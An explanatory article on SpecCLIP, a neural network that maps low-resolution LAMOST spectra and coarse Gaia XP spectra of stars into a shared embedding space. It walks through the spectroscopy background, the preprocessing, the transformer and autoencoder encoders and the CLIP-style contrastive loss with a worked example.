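# SpecCLIP, an AI model for combining stellar spectra from different telescopes

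## What SpecCLIP is and why spectra from different telescopes are hard to combine

SpecCLIP is an AI model that converts a star's spectrum, the star's light measured wavelength by wavelength, into a list of numbers. Spectra of the same star from two very different telescopes should produce similar lists. The telescopes are LAMOST, a Chinese survey telescope on the ground, and Gaia, a European Space Agency satellite.

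The Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily reported on SpecCLIP on 25 February 2026, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Chinese Researchers Develop AI Model to Process Stellar Data from Different Telescopes* (2026), a report from the next day by the news agency Xinhua. In it, Yang Huang, an astronomer at the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, compares SpecCLIP to a "translator" that puts both telescopes' spectra into a "universal language". The report also says the model has helped a search for Earth-like planets. Dou (2026), in *Chinese Scientists Develop AI Model to Decode Star Data Across Telescopes*, repeated most of this on 27 February for the business news service Yicai and added that the study came out in The Astrophysical Journal on 11 February.

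Zhao, Huang and colleagues posted *SpecCLIP*, the paper behind the news, on the preprint server arXiv on 2 July 2025, almost eight months before newspapers reported on it. The press named the National Astronomical Observatories, the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences "and other institutions", which include Zhejiang Laboratory in Hangzhou and the American universities Johns Hopkins, Notre Dame and Ohio State. The first author, Xiaosheng Zhao, lists Johns Hopkins and two Chinese affiliations, and two of the nine authors acknowledge grants from the US National Science Foundation.

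### What a spectrum shows about a star

The deeper layers of a star's surface give off light in a smooth spread of colours. As that light passes through the thinner gas above, atoms absorb some of it, each element at its own set of wavelengths. The star's spectrum is therefore a smooth curve with narrow dips, which astronomers call lines.

Temperature affects both the overall shape of a spectrum and its absorption lines. A hotter star emits a larger share of blue light, which tilts the whole curve. Heat also changes which atoms are in a state to absorb light. The hydrogen line Hβ, at 486 nanometres (nm), deepens with temperature from Sun-like stars up to roughly 10,000 kelvin. *Decoding the Chemical Fossil Record* (Zhao, 2026), the slides of an April 2026 seminar talk, matches spectral lines to stellar properties in a related neural network. The lines are much the same ones a human spectroscopist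 would pick: Hβ for temperature, a group of magnesium lines near 517 nm for the overall content of heavy elements, and neutral iron lines for a finer estimate of iron content.

Surface gravity distinguishes compact stars like the Sun from giants. A giant's mass is spread over a huge radius, so its surface gravity is weak and its outer gas is thin. The outer gas of a compact star is denser, so its atoms collide more often. These collisions widen the range of wavelengths the atoms absorb, which gives strong absorption lines broad wings.

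A star's composition is hard to measure because a single spectral line responds to several properties at once. The magnesium lines near 517 nm deepen if the star contains more magnesium, but they also deepen if the star is cooler, and they broaden if its gravity is higher. Measuring magnesium from these lines alone therefore requires knowing the star's temperature and gravity. Any method has to estimate these properties together or learn from many examples how their effects combine.

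The effort is worthwhile because a star's outer layers mostly keep the composition of the gas that formed it. The Big Bang left hydrogen, helium and a trace of lithium. Stars made nearly all the heavier elements and, when they died, returned some of this material to the gas that formed the next stars. A star with very little iron therefore usually comes from an early generation, and its composition helps narrow down what the first stars produced.

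A second quantity, the ratio of alpha elements to iron, indicates how quickly stars formed. Massive stars explode within millions of years and scatter alpha elements, such as oxygen and magnesium. Another kind of explosion, the Type Ia supernova, starts later and adds a great deal of iron. Where stars formed quickly, the gas was already fairly rich in iron before these later explosions began to lower the ratio, but where they formed slowly, the ratio fell while iron was still scarce. Small galaxies that merged into the Milky Way had their own histories and left their own chemical patterns. Zhao gives the remnants Gaia-Sausage-Enceladus and Sequoia as examples. Astronomers can use those patterns to identify stars from such galaxies billions of years after the merger, if they have abundances for enough stars.

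The usual measure of iron is written [Fe/H]. It compares the number of iron atoms per hydrogen atom in the star with the same ratio in the Sun, on a base-10 logarithmic scale:

[Fe/H] = log₁₀(iron/hydrogen in the star) − log₁₀(iron/hydrogen in the Sun)

The Sun has [Fe/H] = 0 by definition. A star at −1 has a tenth of the Sun's iron relative to hydrogen, a star at −2.5 has about 1/316 (10 to the power −2.5), and a star at −3 has a thousandth. Astronomers call one unit on this scale a dex, and they give errors in dex too. An error of 0.1 dex means the iron is off by about 26 per cent, and an error of 0.3 dex means it is off by a factor of two.

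### Two surveys, two kinds of spectra

LAMOST feeds the light of thousands of stars at a time through optical fibres into spectrographs. Its thirteenth data release, in March 2026, contains about 13.47 million low-resolution spectra from observations between October 2011 and June 2025, according to Xinhua's *Chinese Large Telescope Releases over 30 mln Spectra to International Collaborators* (2026). Gaia scanned the whole sky from space and passed starlight through two simple instruments, a blue photometer (BP) and a red photometer (RP). Astronomers call their output XP spectra, where X stands for B or R.

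The main difference is resolving power, which is the wavelength divided by the smallest wavelength difference the instrument can separate. A higher number means finer detail.

| | LAMOST low-resolution spectra | Gaia XP spectra |
|---|---|---|
| Wavelength range | about 385–900 nm, of which SpecCLIP uses 400–560 nm | 336–1,021 nm |
| Resolving power | about 1,800 | 30–100 (blue), 70–100 (red) |
| Finest detail near 500 nm | about 0.3 nm | about 10 nm |
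| Flux points per spectrum in SpecCLIP | 1,462 | 343 |
| Spectra available in December 2026 | about 13.5 million | about 1.8 billion |

Each value in the third row is 500 nm divided by the value in the second. For LAMOST, 500 nm divided by 1,800 is 0.28 nm. The blue photometer's range of 30 to 100 gives 17 nm to 5 nm, and a middling value of 50 gives 10 nm. LAMOST can therefore separate the three lines of the magnesium group, which lie within about 1.6 nm of one another. In a Gaia XP spectrum, the three lines blur together with many nearby iron lines, leaving only a slight dip in the general level of the light.

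A flux point is one brightness value in the digital spectrum. The counts in the table understate the difference in detail between LAMOST and Gaia. Gaia's 343 points are about 2 nm apart, and its blur spans several of them, so neighbouring points contain largely the same information. If each wavelength range is divided into pieces as wide as its finest detail, the LAMOST window has about 600 pieces and the whole Gaia spectrum has only about 50 to 110, although it covers four times as many nanometres.

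The press got the contrast backwards. The Chinese Academy of Sciences report and Dou both contrast "LAMOST's low-resolution spectra" with "Gaia's high-precision spectra". LAMOST's spectra do count as low-resolution in stellar spectroscopy, where high-resolution surveys such as APOGEE and GALAH work at resolving powers above 20,000. But Gaia's XP spectra are far coarser. Near 500 nm, LAMOST separates details more than thirty times finer than Gaia does. The term "high-precision" probably comes from Gaia's measurements of stellar positions, which are extremely precise.

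Gaia's strength is the number of objects it covers. Its fourth data release came out on 2 December 2026 with measurements of about 2.8 billion objects, according to the Max Planck Institute for Astronomy's *A Bonanza for Astronomy* (2026). ESA's *Gaia DR4 content* lists 1,824,229,813 averaged XP spectra in the release, about 135 for every low-resolution spectrum from LAMOST. The ratio of stars is only roughly the same, because LAMOST observed some stars more than once and both sets contain some galaxies and quasars. Zhao and colleagues write of a Gaia XP database of over two billion stars, but the SpecCLIP team worked before this release, when only about 220 million XP spectra were available.

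LAMOST has detailed spectra for millions of stars and Gaia has blurred spectra for far more, so it would be useful to apply what the detailed spectra reveal to the blurred ones. Blurring the LAMOST spectra to Gaia's level for comparison throws away the detail that makes them valuable, and there is no simple way to sharpen a Gaia spectrum instead. The wavelength ranges also differ. Gaia records red and near-infrared light far outside the window that SpecCLIP uses for LAMOST, and its broad colours carry information about temperature and about dust in front of the star. The spectra also differ in length, so a program built for LAMOST's 1,462 values cannot accept Gaia's 343.

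### Earlier pipelines and their limits

Astronomers already had programs, called pipelines, that estimate stars' temperatures and abundances from their spectra. Some measure the strength of a few chosen lines and use a calibration to convert it into these properties. Others use template matching. They compare the observed spectrum with a library of reference spectra whose properties are known, then find the properties that give the smallest mismatch, interpolating between neighbouring references. LAMOST's official pipeline, LASP, works this way, using a library of real stars' spectra called ELODIE.

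Three later methods replace the library search with a model that predicts a spectrum from a star's properties. The Cannon, from 2015, starts with real stars whose properties are well known. For each wavelength, it fits a simple formula that gives brightness as a function of temperature, gravity and composition. To measure a new star, the program adjusts these properties until the predicted spectrum matches the observed one. The Payne works the same way, but replaces the formula with a neural network trained on synthetic spectra, which are calculated from the theory of stellar atmospheres. DD-Payne (short for "data-driven Payne") trains the network on real spectra and uses the theory to constrain it. For example, the training penalises the network if its predicted brightness changes with magnesium at wavelengths where theory predicts that magnesium has no effect.

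With models such as The Cannon and The Payne, anyone can check which wavelengths change when the magnesium abundance changes, and whether those changes make physical sense. SpecCLIP doesn't offer this advantage because it goes directly from spectrum to property. Zhao and colleagues concede that their networks are not easy to interpret and could in principle rely on accidental correlations.

The older methods also have limits. The best known is in LAMOST's official catalogue, where the LASP pipeline cannot measure iron below about [Fe/H] = −2.5 because the ELODIE library contains too few stars with so little iron. At best, LASP places a star with a true value of −3.5 near −2.5, which overestimates its iron tenfold and makes the rarest and oldest stars hard to distinguish from other old stars. The LAMOST spectrum of such a star may still hold usable information, so this is one area where a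 different method could find something new in old data.

Synthetic spectra avoid that problem because theory can produce a spectrum for any combination of properties, but they do not quite match real ones. The calculations simplify the physics of the atmosphere, the lists of known lines have gaps and errors, and instruments add distortions that the theory does not account for. When a program fits theory to data, these discrepancies can show up as false differences in composition.

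Most pipelines deliver temperature, gravity, iron and a few other elements for one survey. Mass, age and the reddening caused by dust generally need separate programs, each with its own references and systematic errors. If two catalogues differ by 0.1 dex for the same star, the difference may come entirely from how the values were measured. Zhao points out that one survey's pipeline can't simply be applied to another's spectra, because the surveys differ too much in resolution, wavelength range and kinds of star. The older programs are not obsolete, however. *Scalable Stellar Parameter Inference Using Python-based LASP* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster version of LAMOST's own pipeline. Xiao Kong and A-Li Luo co-wrote both that paper and the SpecCLIP paper.

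### What SpecCLIP is meant to do

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, about 43 million in each of SpecCLIP's two main networks. Training means comparing the function's output with the desired output over many examples and adjusting the numbers to shrink the difference. One network handles LAMOST spectra and the other handles Gaia's. Each turns a spectrum into an embedding, usually a list of 768 numbers. No single number in the list stands for temperature or iron, but spectra of similar stars should have embeddings that lie close together. Press reports call this shared space of embeddings a "universal language". The team first trains the two networks separately, then adjusts them to bring the embeddings of the same star closer together. SpecCLIP takes this last step and its name from CLIP, a 2021 method for matching pictures with captions, but it works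 only with spectra.

Most of this training needs no labels, which are values that astronomers accept as correct for a star, often from a sharper spectrum taken by another survey. The team does need labels to estimate an actual temperature or abundance, and using them brings back a milder form of the library problem. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that all their labels ultimately derive from physical models of stars. The model can estimate iron abundances below [Fe/H] = −2.5 partly because they added collections of very iron-poor stars to the labelled set. That set reaches down to about −4, and the model has no labelled stars to learn from below that.

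The first of SpecCLIP's four uses is to estimate a star's properties. An additional, much smaller network takes the embedding and returns a number. In the main set-up, the team trains a separate small network for each property, although Xinhua reported that the model predicts temperature, gravity and abundances "in one go".

Two figures describe how good such estimates are. The first, σ, is the typical scatter of the errors, in the units of the quantity itself, and lower is better. The second, R², compares the errors with the natural spread among the stars:

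R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the mean)

R² is 1 for a perfect method, 0 for one that guesses the average for every star, and negative for anything worse. A method can do well on σ and badly on R². When the team fed LAMOST spectra straight into a small network, without any embedding, the iron estimates had a σ of 0.070 dex, or about 17 per cent, which looks excellent, but an R² of −0.882. The team calculates σ in a way that gives little weight to extreme errors, whereas R² squares every error, so a few very large ones can lower it drastically. A low σ alone is therefore little evidence that a method works on the unusual stars at the edges, which are often the interesting ones.

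The second use is translation, in which the model takes a star's LAMOST spectrum and predicts what Gaia would record, or the reverse. The third is search. An astronomer with the LAMOST spectrum of a rare kind of star can look for the Gaia spectra with the nearest embeddings, without first deciding what property makes the star unusual.

The fourth use, flagging odd objects, builds on translation. If the predicted Gaia spectrum differs greatly from the real one, the source may not be a normal single star but, for instance, two stars too close together to separate. It could also be an ordinary star behind a lot of dust, which the model may not have learned to handle. Xinhua's report lists identifying peculiar objects among the model's abilities, but Zhao and colleagues present it as a possibility and leave the systematic work for later.

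## Preparing the spectra and training an encoder for each telescope

All four uses depend on the two networks, called encoders, that produce the embeddings. The team first trains each encoder separately on unlabelled spectra, a stage known as pre-training. It removes the overall colour from LAMOST spectra but keeps it in Gaia spectra, and it ends up with a different type of network for each.

### Choosing and flattening the LAMOST spectra

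Zhao and colleagues started from LAMOST's eleventh data release, which contains more than 10 million low-resolution spectra, and kept 966,082 of them. They required a signal-to-noise ratio above 50 in blue-green light, which means random errors below about 2 per cent in a typical brightness value, and a star brighter than magnitude 15.8. (Larger magnitudes mean fainter stars, and 15.8 is roughly 8,000 times fainter than the faintest stars visible to the naked eye.) The team trained on nine tenths of these spectra and used the rest to check progress.

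Most stars in the survey belong to the temperature classes A, F, G and K, which run from about 10,000 kelvin down to about 4,000. The team balanced these four classes as far as it could and added stars from all the other classes. It also tried to balance giants and dwarfs (compact stars like the Sun), but LAMOST has observed far fewer giants, so the final set has about 3.8 dwarfs for every giant.

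The next step cuts each spectrum to 400–560 nm, where the team expects the most informative lines, leaving 1,462 points. *Finetuning Stellar Spectra Foundation Models with LoRA* (Zhao, Ting and colleagues, 2025) specifies that the points are evenly spaced in the logarithm of wavelength, so each wavelength is about 0.023 per cent longer than the one before. This spacing suits moving stars because motion towards or away from Earth changes all of a star's wavelengths by the same factor. On a logarithmic grid, that shifts the whole pattern of lines sideways without changing its shape, by one point for every 69 kilometres per second.

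The cut discards a good deal of what LAMOST records, including the hydrogen line Hα at 656 nm, three strong calcium lines between 850 and 866 nm, and the broad titanium oxide bands that dominate the red light of the coolest stars. At the blue end, it also removes a calcium line at 393 nm that stays visible when most iron lines have faded. Searches for very iron-poor stars, one of SpecCLIP's main applications, have relied on that line for decades. In *Generalization from Low- to Moderate-Resolution Spectra with Neural Networks* (2026), Zhao, Ting and colleagues list the blue-only training as a limitation of their work with SpecCLIP. The spectrum encoder in *AstroM3* (2024), a model that combines several kinds of astronomical data, uses a wider range, from 385 to 900 nm.

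The team then removes the continuum, the smooth curve the spectrum would follow without absorption lines. Their program first smooths the spectrum with a median filter, which replaces each value with the middle value among seven neighbours. It then fits a fifth-order polynomial, a curve with at most four peaks and troughs. The absorption lines pull this first fit too low, so the program uses it to fill in the dips and fits a new curve to the result. It repeats this ten times so that the curve rises towards the continuum.

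For hot stars, whose spectra peak below 450 nm, the program first bridges three stretches of the spectrum, at 403–416, 427–441 and 480–494 nm. Each contains a hydrogen line that is broad and deep in hot stars and would otherwise pull the curve down. The program then divides the spectrum by the finished curve, which gives values near 1 where nothing absorbs light and 0.7 where a line removes 30 per cent of it.

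This division discards information about temperature, which affects the slope of the continuum. But dust also changes the slope, as do the optical fibres and spectrographs, which transmit some colours better than others. The lines are less affected and still depend on temperature. The procedure works worst for cool, iron-rich stars, whose blue spectra are so crowded with lines that almost no wavelength shows the true continuum. The fitted curve is then too low, so every line looks too shallow. A network can learn to correct for this if the error is the same in all similar stars, but noise can shift the curve from one spectrum to the next.

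### Learning by filling in hidden pieces

The program then rescales each spectrum again, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation so that all spectra vary by the same amount. On its own, this step would make the weak lines of an iron-poor star look as strong as those of other stars, because a spectrum with weak lines has a small standard deviation. The team therefore also gives the network the logarithm of the original standard deviation.

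The program then cuts the spectrum into overlapping pieces of 20 points, each starting 10 points after the one before. These pieces are called tokens, like the word fragments that a language model processes, and each covers a little over 2 nm. Because of the overlap, any feature up to 10 points wide falls completely inside at least one token.

Zhao and colleagues count 146 tokens, plus one for the standard deviation. But (1,462 − 20) / 10 + 1 = 145.2, which gives only 145 whole pieces. Elsewhere they describe the encoder's output as 146 lists of 768 numbers, so the figure of 146 probably already includes the extra token. The difference doesn't affect the results.

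The network that processes the tokens is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Its main operation, attention, lets every token draw on every other token. From the numbers that represent each token, the network calculates three new lists: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. The weight that token *i* gives to token *j* is

w_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

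Here q_i · k_j means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results, and *d* is the length of the lists. The sum in the denominator runs over all tokens, so the weights for token *i* add to 1. The token then receives the weighted average of all the values *v*, and a small fully connected network processes each token separately. SpecCLIP's encoder has six such layers, each running six attention calculations in parallel. Attention by itself ignores the order of the tokens, so the network also adds a learned list of numbers to each token to mark its position.

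Attention suits stellar spectra because lines far apart in wavelength help to interpret one another. A single layer can combine the magnesium lines with the temperature-sensitive Hβ line, which helps to separate the effects of magnesium and temperature. The design comes from *AstroCLIP* (2023), a model for galaxies whose spectrum encoder loosely follows the language model GPT-2. This encoder and AstroCLIP's both learn by filling in gaps in spectra, rather than by predicting what comes next, as GPT-2 does with words.

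To make the gaps, the training program divides the sequence of tokens into six segments of 24 and hides a run of 20 tokens at a random position in each, replacing their contents with zeros. That hides 120 tokens, about 82 per cent of the spectrum, and leaves around four visible tokens per segment. The network has to reconstruct the hidden tokens, and its error, the masked loss, is

L = (1 / Σ m_t) × Σ m_t ‖f_t − x_t‖²

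Here x_t is the true content of token *t*, f_t is the network's reconstruction, and m_t is 1 for hidden tokens and 0 for visible ones. The squared double bars denote the sum of squared differences over the points in the token. Only hidden tokens count toward the loss, so the network can't lower it by copying visible ones. To keep the loss low, it has to learn how lines in one part of a spectrum relate to lines in another. Temperature, gravity and composition cause most of these relationships, so the embedding should come to reflect those three properties.

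The hidden tokens have to form long runs because neighbouring tokens overlap. If the program hid a single token, the network could copy its first ten points from the token before it and its last ten from the token after it. *Self-Supervised Representation Learning for JWST Galaxy Images and Low Resolution Spectra* (2026) gives the same reason for hiding neighbouring tokens together, although its runs are only two tokens long. A run of 20 tokens in SpecCLIP covers 210 points, and only the ten at each end also appear in a visible token. The other 190 cover about 22 nm near the middle of the range, so one run can hide the whole magnesium group and everything around it.

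Hiding 82 per cent is a lot compared with *AstroSpecLM* (2026), a model that connects spectra with text. Its encoder also uses pieces of 20 points with a step of 10, but its training hides ten runs of 30 tokens out of 778, or at most 39 per cent. Hiding more may lead the network to learn broad physical patterns, or it may leave too little evidence to predict the fine details where the rarer elements show up. Zhao and colleagues report no test of other proportions.

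The squared error in the loss is also debatable. A faulty detector value can be far from any sensible prediction, and squaring gives that error a large weight. *AstroSpecLM* leaves values with known faults out of its loss, but SpecCLIP's formula does not exclude them. Zhao and colleagues switch to absolute errors for the later stage that matches the two telescopes, partly because LAMOST spectra sometimes contain unflagged bad values. This is an equally good reason to use absolute errors in pre-training.

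After training, the encoder turns each token into a list of 768 numbers that depends on the whole spectrum. Averaging these lists over all tokens gives one embedding for the star.

### Keeping the colour in Gaia's spectra

For Gaia, the team took one million XP spectra, about 80 per cent of them from stars that LAMOST had also observed. It did not filter the matched spectra by signal-to-noise ratio. The main preparation step was to divide each spectrum by its own brightness at 550 nm, near the middle of the yellow-green V band. This removes the star's overall brightness, which depends largely on its distance, and keeps the shape of the spectrum. Each remaining value is the ratio of the light at one wavelength to the light at 550 nm, which astronomers call a colour.

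Removing the continuum from Gaia's spectra would leave very little. A line that blocks all the light over 0.2 nm becomes a dip of about 2 per cent when Gaia's blue photometer spreads it over 10 nm. Zhao and colleagues reason that in such coarse spectra, broad colour can distinguish stars better than individual lines do. The slopes of Gaia's spectra are also more reliable than those of LAMOST's, because the satellite observes every star with the same two photometers from above the atmosphere.

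The drawback of keeping the colour is that dust dims blue light more than red, which makes a star look cooler than it is. A Gaia embedding has to represent the effects of both temperature and dust, and the networks that use it have to separate them. Keeping the colour also makes the dust measurable. When the team estimated reddening from the pre-trained embeddings, it got an R² of 0.92 from Gaia and 0.71 from LAMOST.

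The LAMOST figure is surprisingly high, since dividing out the continuum removes most of what dust does to a spectrum. Part of it may come from weak absorption bands, including one near 443 nm, left by gas and large molecules between the stars. The network could also be making a fair guess at the dust from the kind of star, because some kinds tend to be far away in the dusty disc of the Milky Way. That guess would fail for a star in an unusual place.

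The Gaia encoder that the team prefers is the first half of an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. The encoder turns the 343 brightness values, plus the spectrum's mean and standard deviation, into 768 numbers, and the second half turns those numbers back into the spectrum. Both halves use fully connected layers without attention, and no part of the input is hidden during training.

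Autoencoders usually have a narrow middle, which forces them to compress their input. This one has a middle more than twice as wide as its input, so in principle it could pass the spectrum through unchanged. Its embeddings are still useful. A small network that estimates iron abundance from them has a σ of 0.126 dex, compared with 0.469 dex for one that works from the spectra directly. Since the embedding cannot contain information about the star that the spectrum lacks, the gain must come from putting the same information in a form that is easier for a small network to use. Some of the gain may come simply from better-scaled numbers.

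To test how much embedding width matters, the team trained versions with embeddings of 256, 343, 512 and 768 numbers. The scatter in iron was 0.128, 0.127, 0.129 and 0.126 dex, and the scatter in temperature was 201, 203, 196 and 199 kelvin. Zhao and colleagues conclude that compression does not explain the good results and that learning useful features matters more. They add that the wider versions have more adjustable parameters, which may account for some of their small advantage.

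The test shows little about compression, because even the smallest of the four sizes, 256 numbers, is more than enough to hold all the information in a spectrum. Gaia's third data release describes each XP spectrum by 110 coefficients, 55 for each photometer, and the 343 points are calculated from these. An embedding of 50 or 20 numbers would have tested compression better.

### Transformer against autoencoder

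The team built both types of network for each telescope, and each network has about 42.7 million adjustable parameters. The table gives surface gravity and iron on base-10 logarithmic scales. A GPU-hour is one hour of computing on one graphics processor.

| | LAMOST transformer | LAMOST autoencoder | Gaia transformer | Gaia autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron, σ (dex) | 0.066 | 0.070 | 0.137 | 0.126 |
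| Iron, R² | 0.939 | 0.905 | 0.867 | 0.884 |
| Temperature, σ (kelvin) | 147 | 182 | 215 | 199 |
| Surface gravity, σ (dex) | 0.091 | 0.084 | 0.206 | 0.206 |
| Passes through the training data | 128 | 128 | 191 | 191 |
| Training time | 20 hours on 8 GPUs | 140 minutes on 4 GPUs | 40 hours on 8 GPUs | 150 minutes on 4 GPUs |
| GPU-hours | 160 | 9 | 320 | 10 |

For LAMOST, the transformer has a higher R² than the autoencoder on 16 of the 17 properties tested, all except magnesium. Many of the margins are small, and the autoencoder has lower scatter for surface gravity. For Gaia, the autoencoder is better or equal on temperature, gravity, iron, carbon, nitrogen and the alpha elements. The team therefore uses the transformer for LAMOST and the autoencoder for Gaia. Training the pair takes about 170 GPU-hours. Zhao and colleagues have released both models, along with the Gaia transformer.

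The SpecCLIP paper suggests that transformers are worth using for long spectra but are unnecessarily complicated for short ones. That is plausible, but the two transformers differ in more than the length of their input. The Gaia version treats each point as a token, and its training hides six runs of 20 tokens out of 345, or about 35 per cent. Gaia's blur spreads over several points, so the visible points beside each gap reveal the values at its edges. The Gaia transformer's training task was therefore easier and rather different, and its weaker result may reflect the choice of tokens and masking as much as the type of network.

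Zhao and colleagues acknowledge another problem, which is that they gave both types of model the same number of passes through the data, although different architectures need different amounts of training to reach their best. Even with the same number of passes, the transformers took 17 and 32 times as much computation to train, mainly because a transformer applies its parameters to every token, while an autoencoder applies them once per spectrum. The autoencoders also adjusted their parameters twice as often per pass, because each GPU handled 64 spectra at a time and they were trained on half as many GPUs.

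A fairer comparison would tune each network separately and stop training it at its best point. The JWST team did something like this for their spectrum encoder. They searched over possible settings, trained every candidate for 300 passes, and checked every 20 passes how well a simple model could estimate a galaxy's redshift from the embeddings. For the final encoder, they kept the version with the lowest reconstruction error on spectra outside the training set, because later versions could overfit. Without such a search, SpecCLIP's comparison supports the SpecCLIP team's choice for these particular networks and training schedules, but it is weak evidence about transformers and autoencoders in general.

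### Stars missing from the training sets

The strict selection gives the LAMOST encoder clean training spectra, but many of the spectra astronomers want to analyse are noisier. The team later uses the encoder on labelled stars with a signal-to-noise ratio as low as 20, although its training set included no spectra that noisy. At that ratio, random errors are about 5 per cent and can hide weak lines completely. The brightness limit also tends to exclude the most distant stars in the survey, because they are usually the faintest.

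Giants make up only about a fifth of the set, or some 200,000 spectra. That is still a large number, but giants are especially valuable for mapping the outer Milky Way because they are bright enough to observe at great distances.

The shortage is much worse for rare types. The loss is an average over all spectra, so a kind of star that makes up one in 10,000 of them supplies about 97 examples and has almost no influence on training. The team describes no attempt to balance iron content at this stage. The very iron-poor stars in the labelled set are used only after the encoder has been trained.

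Zhao and colleagues also do not report excluding their test stars from pre-training, so the encoder may have trained on some of the spectra later used to test it. Pre-training did not use those stars' labels, so the advantage is probably small, but results on completely new spectra could be slightly worse.

LAMOST's location in northern China biases the Gaia training set. The telescope cannot point far enough south to observe the centre of the Milky Way, where many stars lie behind thick dust. About 80 per cent of the Gaia spectra are of stars that LAMOST has observed, so any examples from that region must come from the remaining 200,000 or so.

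## Matching the two kinds of spectra star by star

After pre-training, each encoder turns a spectrum into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. The two encoders were trained separately on different data, so the tenth number in a star's LAMOST embedding has no connection with the tenth number in its Gaia embedding. Zhao and colleagues compared the embeddings on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation, and got a score of 0.05. The next stage, contrastive alignment, trains the model on pairs of spectra to make the two embeddings of the same star more similar and those of different stars less similar.

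### From captions to spectra

The method comes from CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI developed for photographs. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million images from the internet, each paired with text. They first had a network predict the exact words of each caption, but it learned slowly because people can describe the same photo in many ways. They then gave the model the easier task of matching each image in a batch to its caption, which was about four times as efficient as even a simplified form of word prediction.

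The trained model could sort photos into categories without labelled examples, by comparing each photo's embedding with the embeddings of the category names. On ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, it was as accurate as the older network ResNet-50, which had learned from 1.28 million labelled images.

*AstroCLIP* brought the idea to astronomy in 2023. Its training set paired images of 197,632 galaxies with their spectra from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI). The argument for matching them is that both are filtered, noisy views of the same galaxy, so whatever they have in common should reflect the galaxy itself, even though a spectrum does not describe an image the way a caption does.

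AstroCLIP also changed the order of training. CLIP had 400 million matched pairs, enough to train its two encoders on them from scratch. The AstroCLIP team had 76 million galaxy images but fewer than 200,000 pairs, so it pre-trained each encoder separately and matched them afterwards. SpecCLIP follows the same order.

Buck and Schwarz (2024), in *Deep Multimodal Representation Learning for Stellar Spectra*, applied contrastive training to stars about nine months before the SpecCLIP paper appeared. They matched Gaia's XP spectra with those from another Gaia instrument, the Radial Velocity Spectrometer, which records a narrow band of near-infrared light in much finer detail. They trained on 841,300 stars and used embeddings of only 32 numbers. They reasoned that eight basic properties and up to 20 element abundances describe a star, and 32 is the next power of two above 28. They estimated each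 star's properties from the 13 stars with the nearest embeddings, which gave an R² of 0.987 for temperature and 0.849 for alpha elements. They also trained a decoder to predict the detailed spectrum from the coarse one.

Earlier work had already aligned two kinds of stellar spectra and translated between them. SpecCLIP differs mainly in using spectra from two separate observatories and in combining matching, translation and reconstruction in a single training stage.

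### How SpecCLIP processes a pair

Zhao and colleagues collected 820,568 pairs of spectra, each with one LAMOST spectrum and one Gaia XP spectrum of the same star. They set aside a tenth for checks, leaving about 738,500 for training. This stage needs no labels beyond knowing which spectra belong to the same star.

Each spectrum first goes through its pre-trained encoder and then through a smaller projection network with about 7.1 million adjustable numbers, or parameters. For LAMOST, the projection network uses attention to combine the encoder's 146 lists of 768 numbers. It compares each list with one learned query, the same for every star, and calculates a weighted average of the lists. Training can therefore give more weight to the parts of the spectrum that are most useful for matching, whereas the pre-trained embedding is a plain average. This weighted average then passes through fully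 connected layers. The Gaia autoencoder already produces a single list, so its projection network has only fully connected layers. The team sized the two projection networks to have the same number of parameters.

The encoders were probably kept fixed during this stage, though the SpecCLIP paper does not specify this. The best evidence is the team's paper on fine-tuning with LoRA, a method for adapting a trained model with little compute. In it, Zhao and colleagues describe the encoders as trained separately and only the projection networks as trained with the contrastive loss. The training time is also consistent with fixed encoders, since alignment took about three hours on eight GPUs, while training the LAMOST encoder alone took 20 hours on the same number.

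The projection networks complicate any comparison between aligned and unaligned embeddings. Besides being matched, an aligned LAMOST embedding has gone through 7.1 million extra parameters and a learned average. If it gives better estimates, some of the gain may come from the larger network. A version with the same projection networks and decoders but without matching would separate these effects, though Zhao and colleagues do not report one.

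### The matching loss

The program next scales every projected embedding to length 1 by dividing each of its numbers by the square root of the sum of their squares. It can then measure how similar two embeddings are by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results. This gives the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

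For a batch of *N* stars, the program compares every Gaia embedding with every LAMOST embedding. The results form a table with *N* rows and *N* columns. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is

ℓ_ij = τ × (z_i^Gaia · z_j^LAMOST)

where *z* is an embedding of length 1 and τ is a fixed factor of 15.5. The true pairs lie on the diagonal, where *i* equals *j*. The contrastive loss is

L_clip = (1 / 2N) × Σ_i [ −log( exp(ℓ_ii) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_ij) ) − log( exp(ℓ_ii) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_ji) ) ]

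The first fraction converts row *i* into probabilities and selects the probability of the true match. It measures how well the model finds the LAMOST spectrum that belongs to a given Gaia spectrum. The second fraction does the same with column *i*, measuring how well the model finds the Gaia spectrum that belongs to a given LAMOST spectrum. The loss includes both because a pair can be matched correctly in only one direction. For instance, a Gaia spectrum may be closest to its true LAMOST partner, while that LAMOST spectrum is even closer to another star's Gaia spectrum.

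To illustrate the calculation, suppose a row has only three candidates. The Gaia embedding has a similarity of 0.78 to its true LAMOST partner, 0.60 to a fairly similar star and 0.10 to a very different one. A similarity of 0.78 is typical of true pairs in the trained model.

| Candidate | Similarity | Times 15.5 | Exponential | Probability | Probability with a factor of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
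| True match | 0.78 | 12.09 | 178,082 | 0.94 | 0.43 |
| Similar star | 0.60 | 9.30 | 10,938 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| Different star | 0.10 | 1.55 | 4.7 | 0.00002 | 0.22 |

Each candidate's probability is its exponential divided by the sum of all three exponentials. The row's loss is the negative natural logarithm of the true match's probability, or −log(0.94) = 0.06. With the same similarities but a factor of 1, the true match would get a probability of only 0.43, and the loss would be 0.85.

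The factor also affects which wrong candidates training pushes away most, because the push on each is proportional to its probability. With a factor of 15.5, nearly all of the push acts on the similar star, which the model is most likely to confuse with the true match. With a factor of 1, much of it would act on stars that already look very different.

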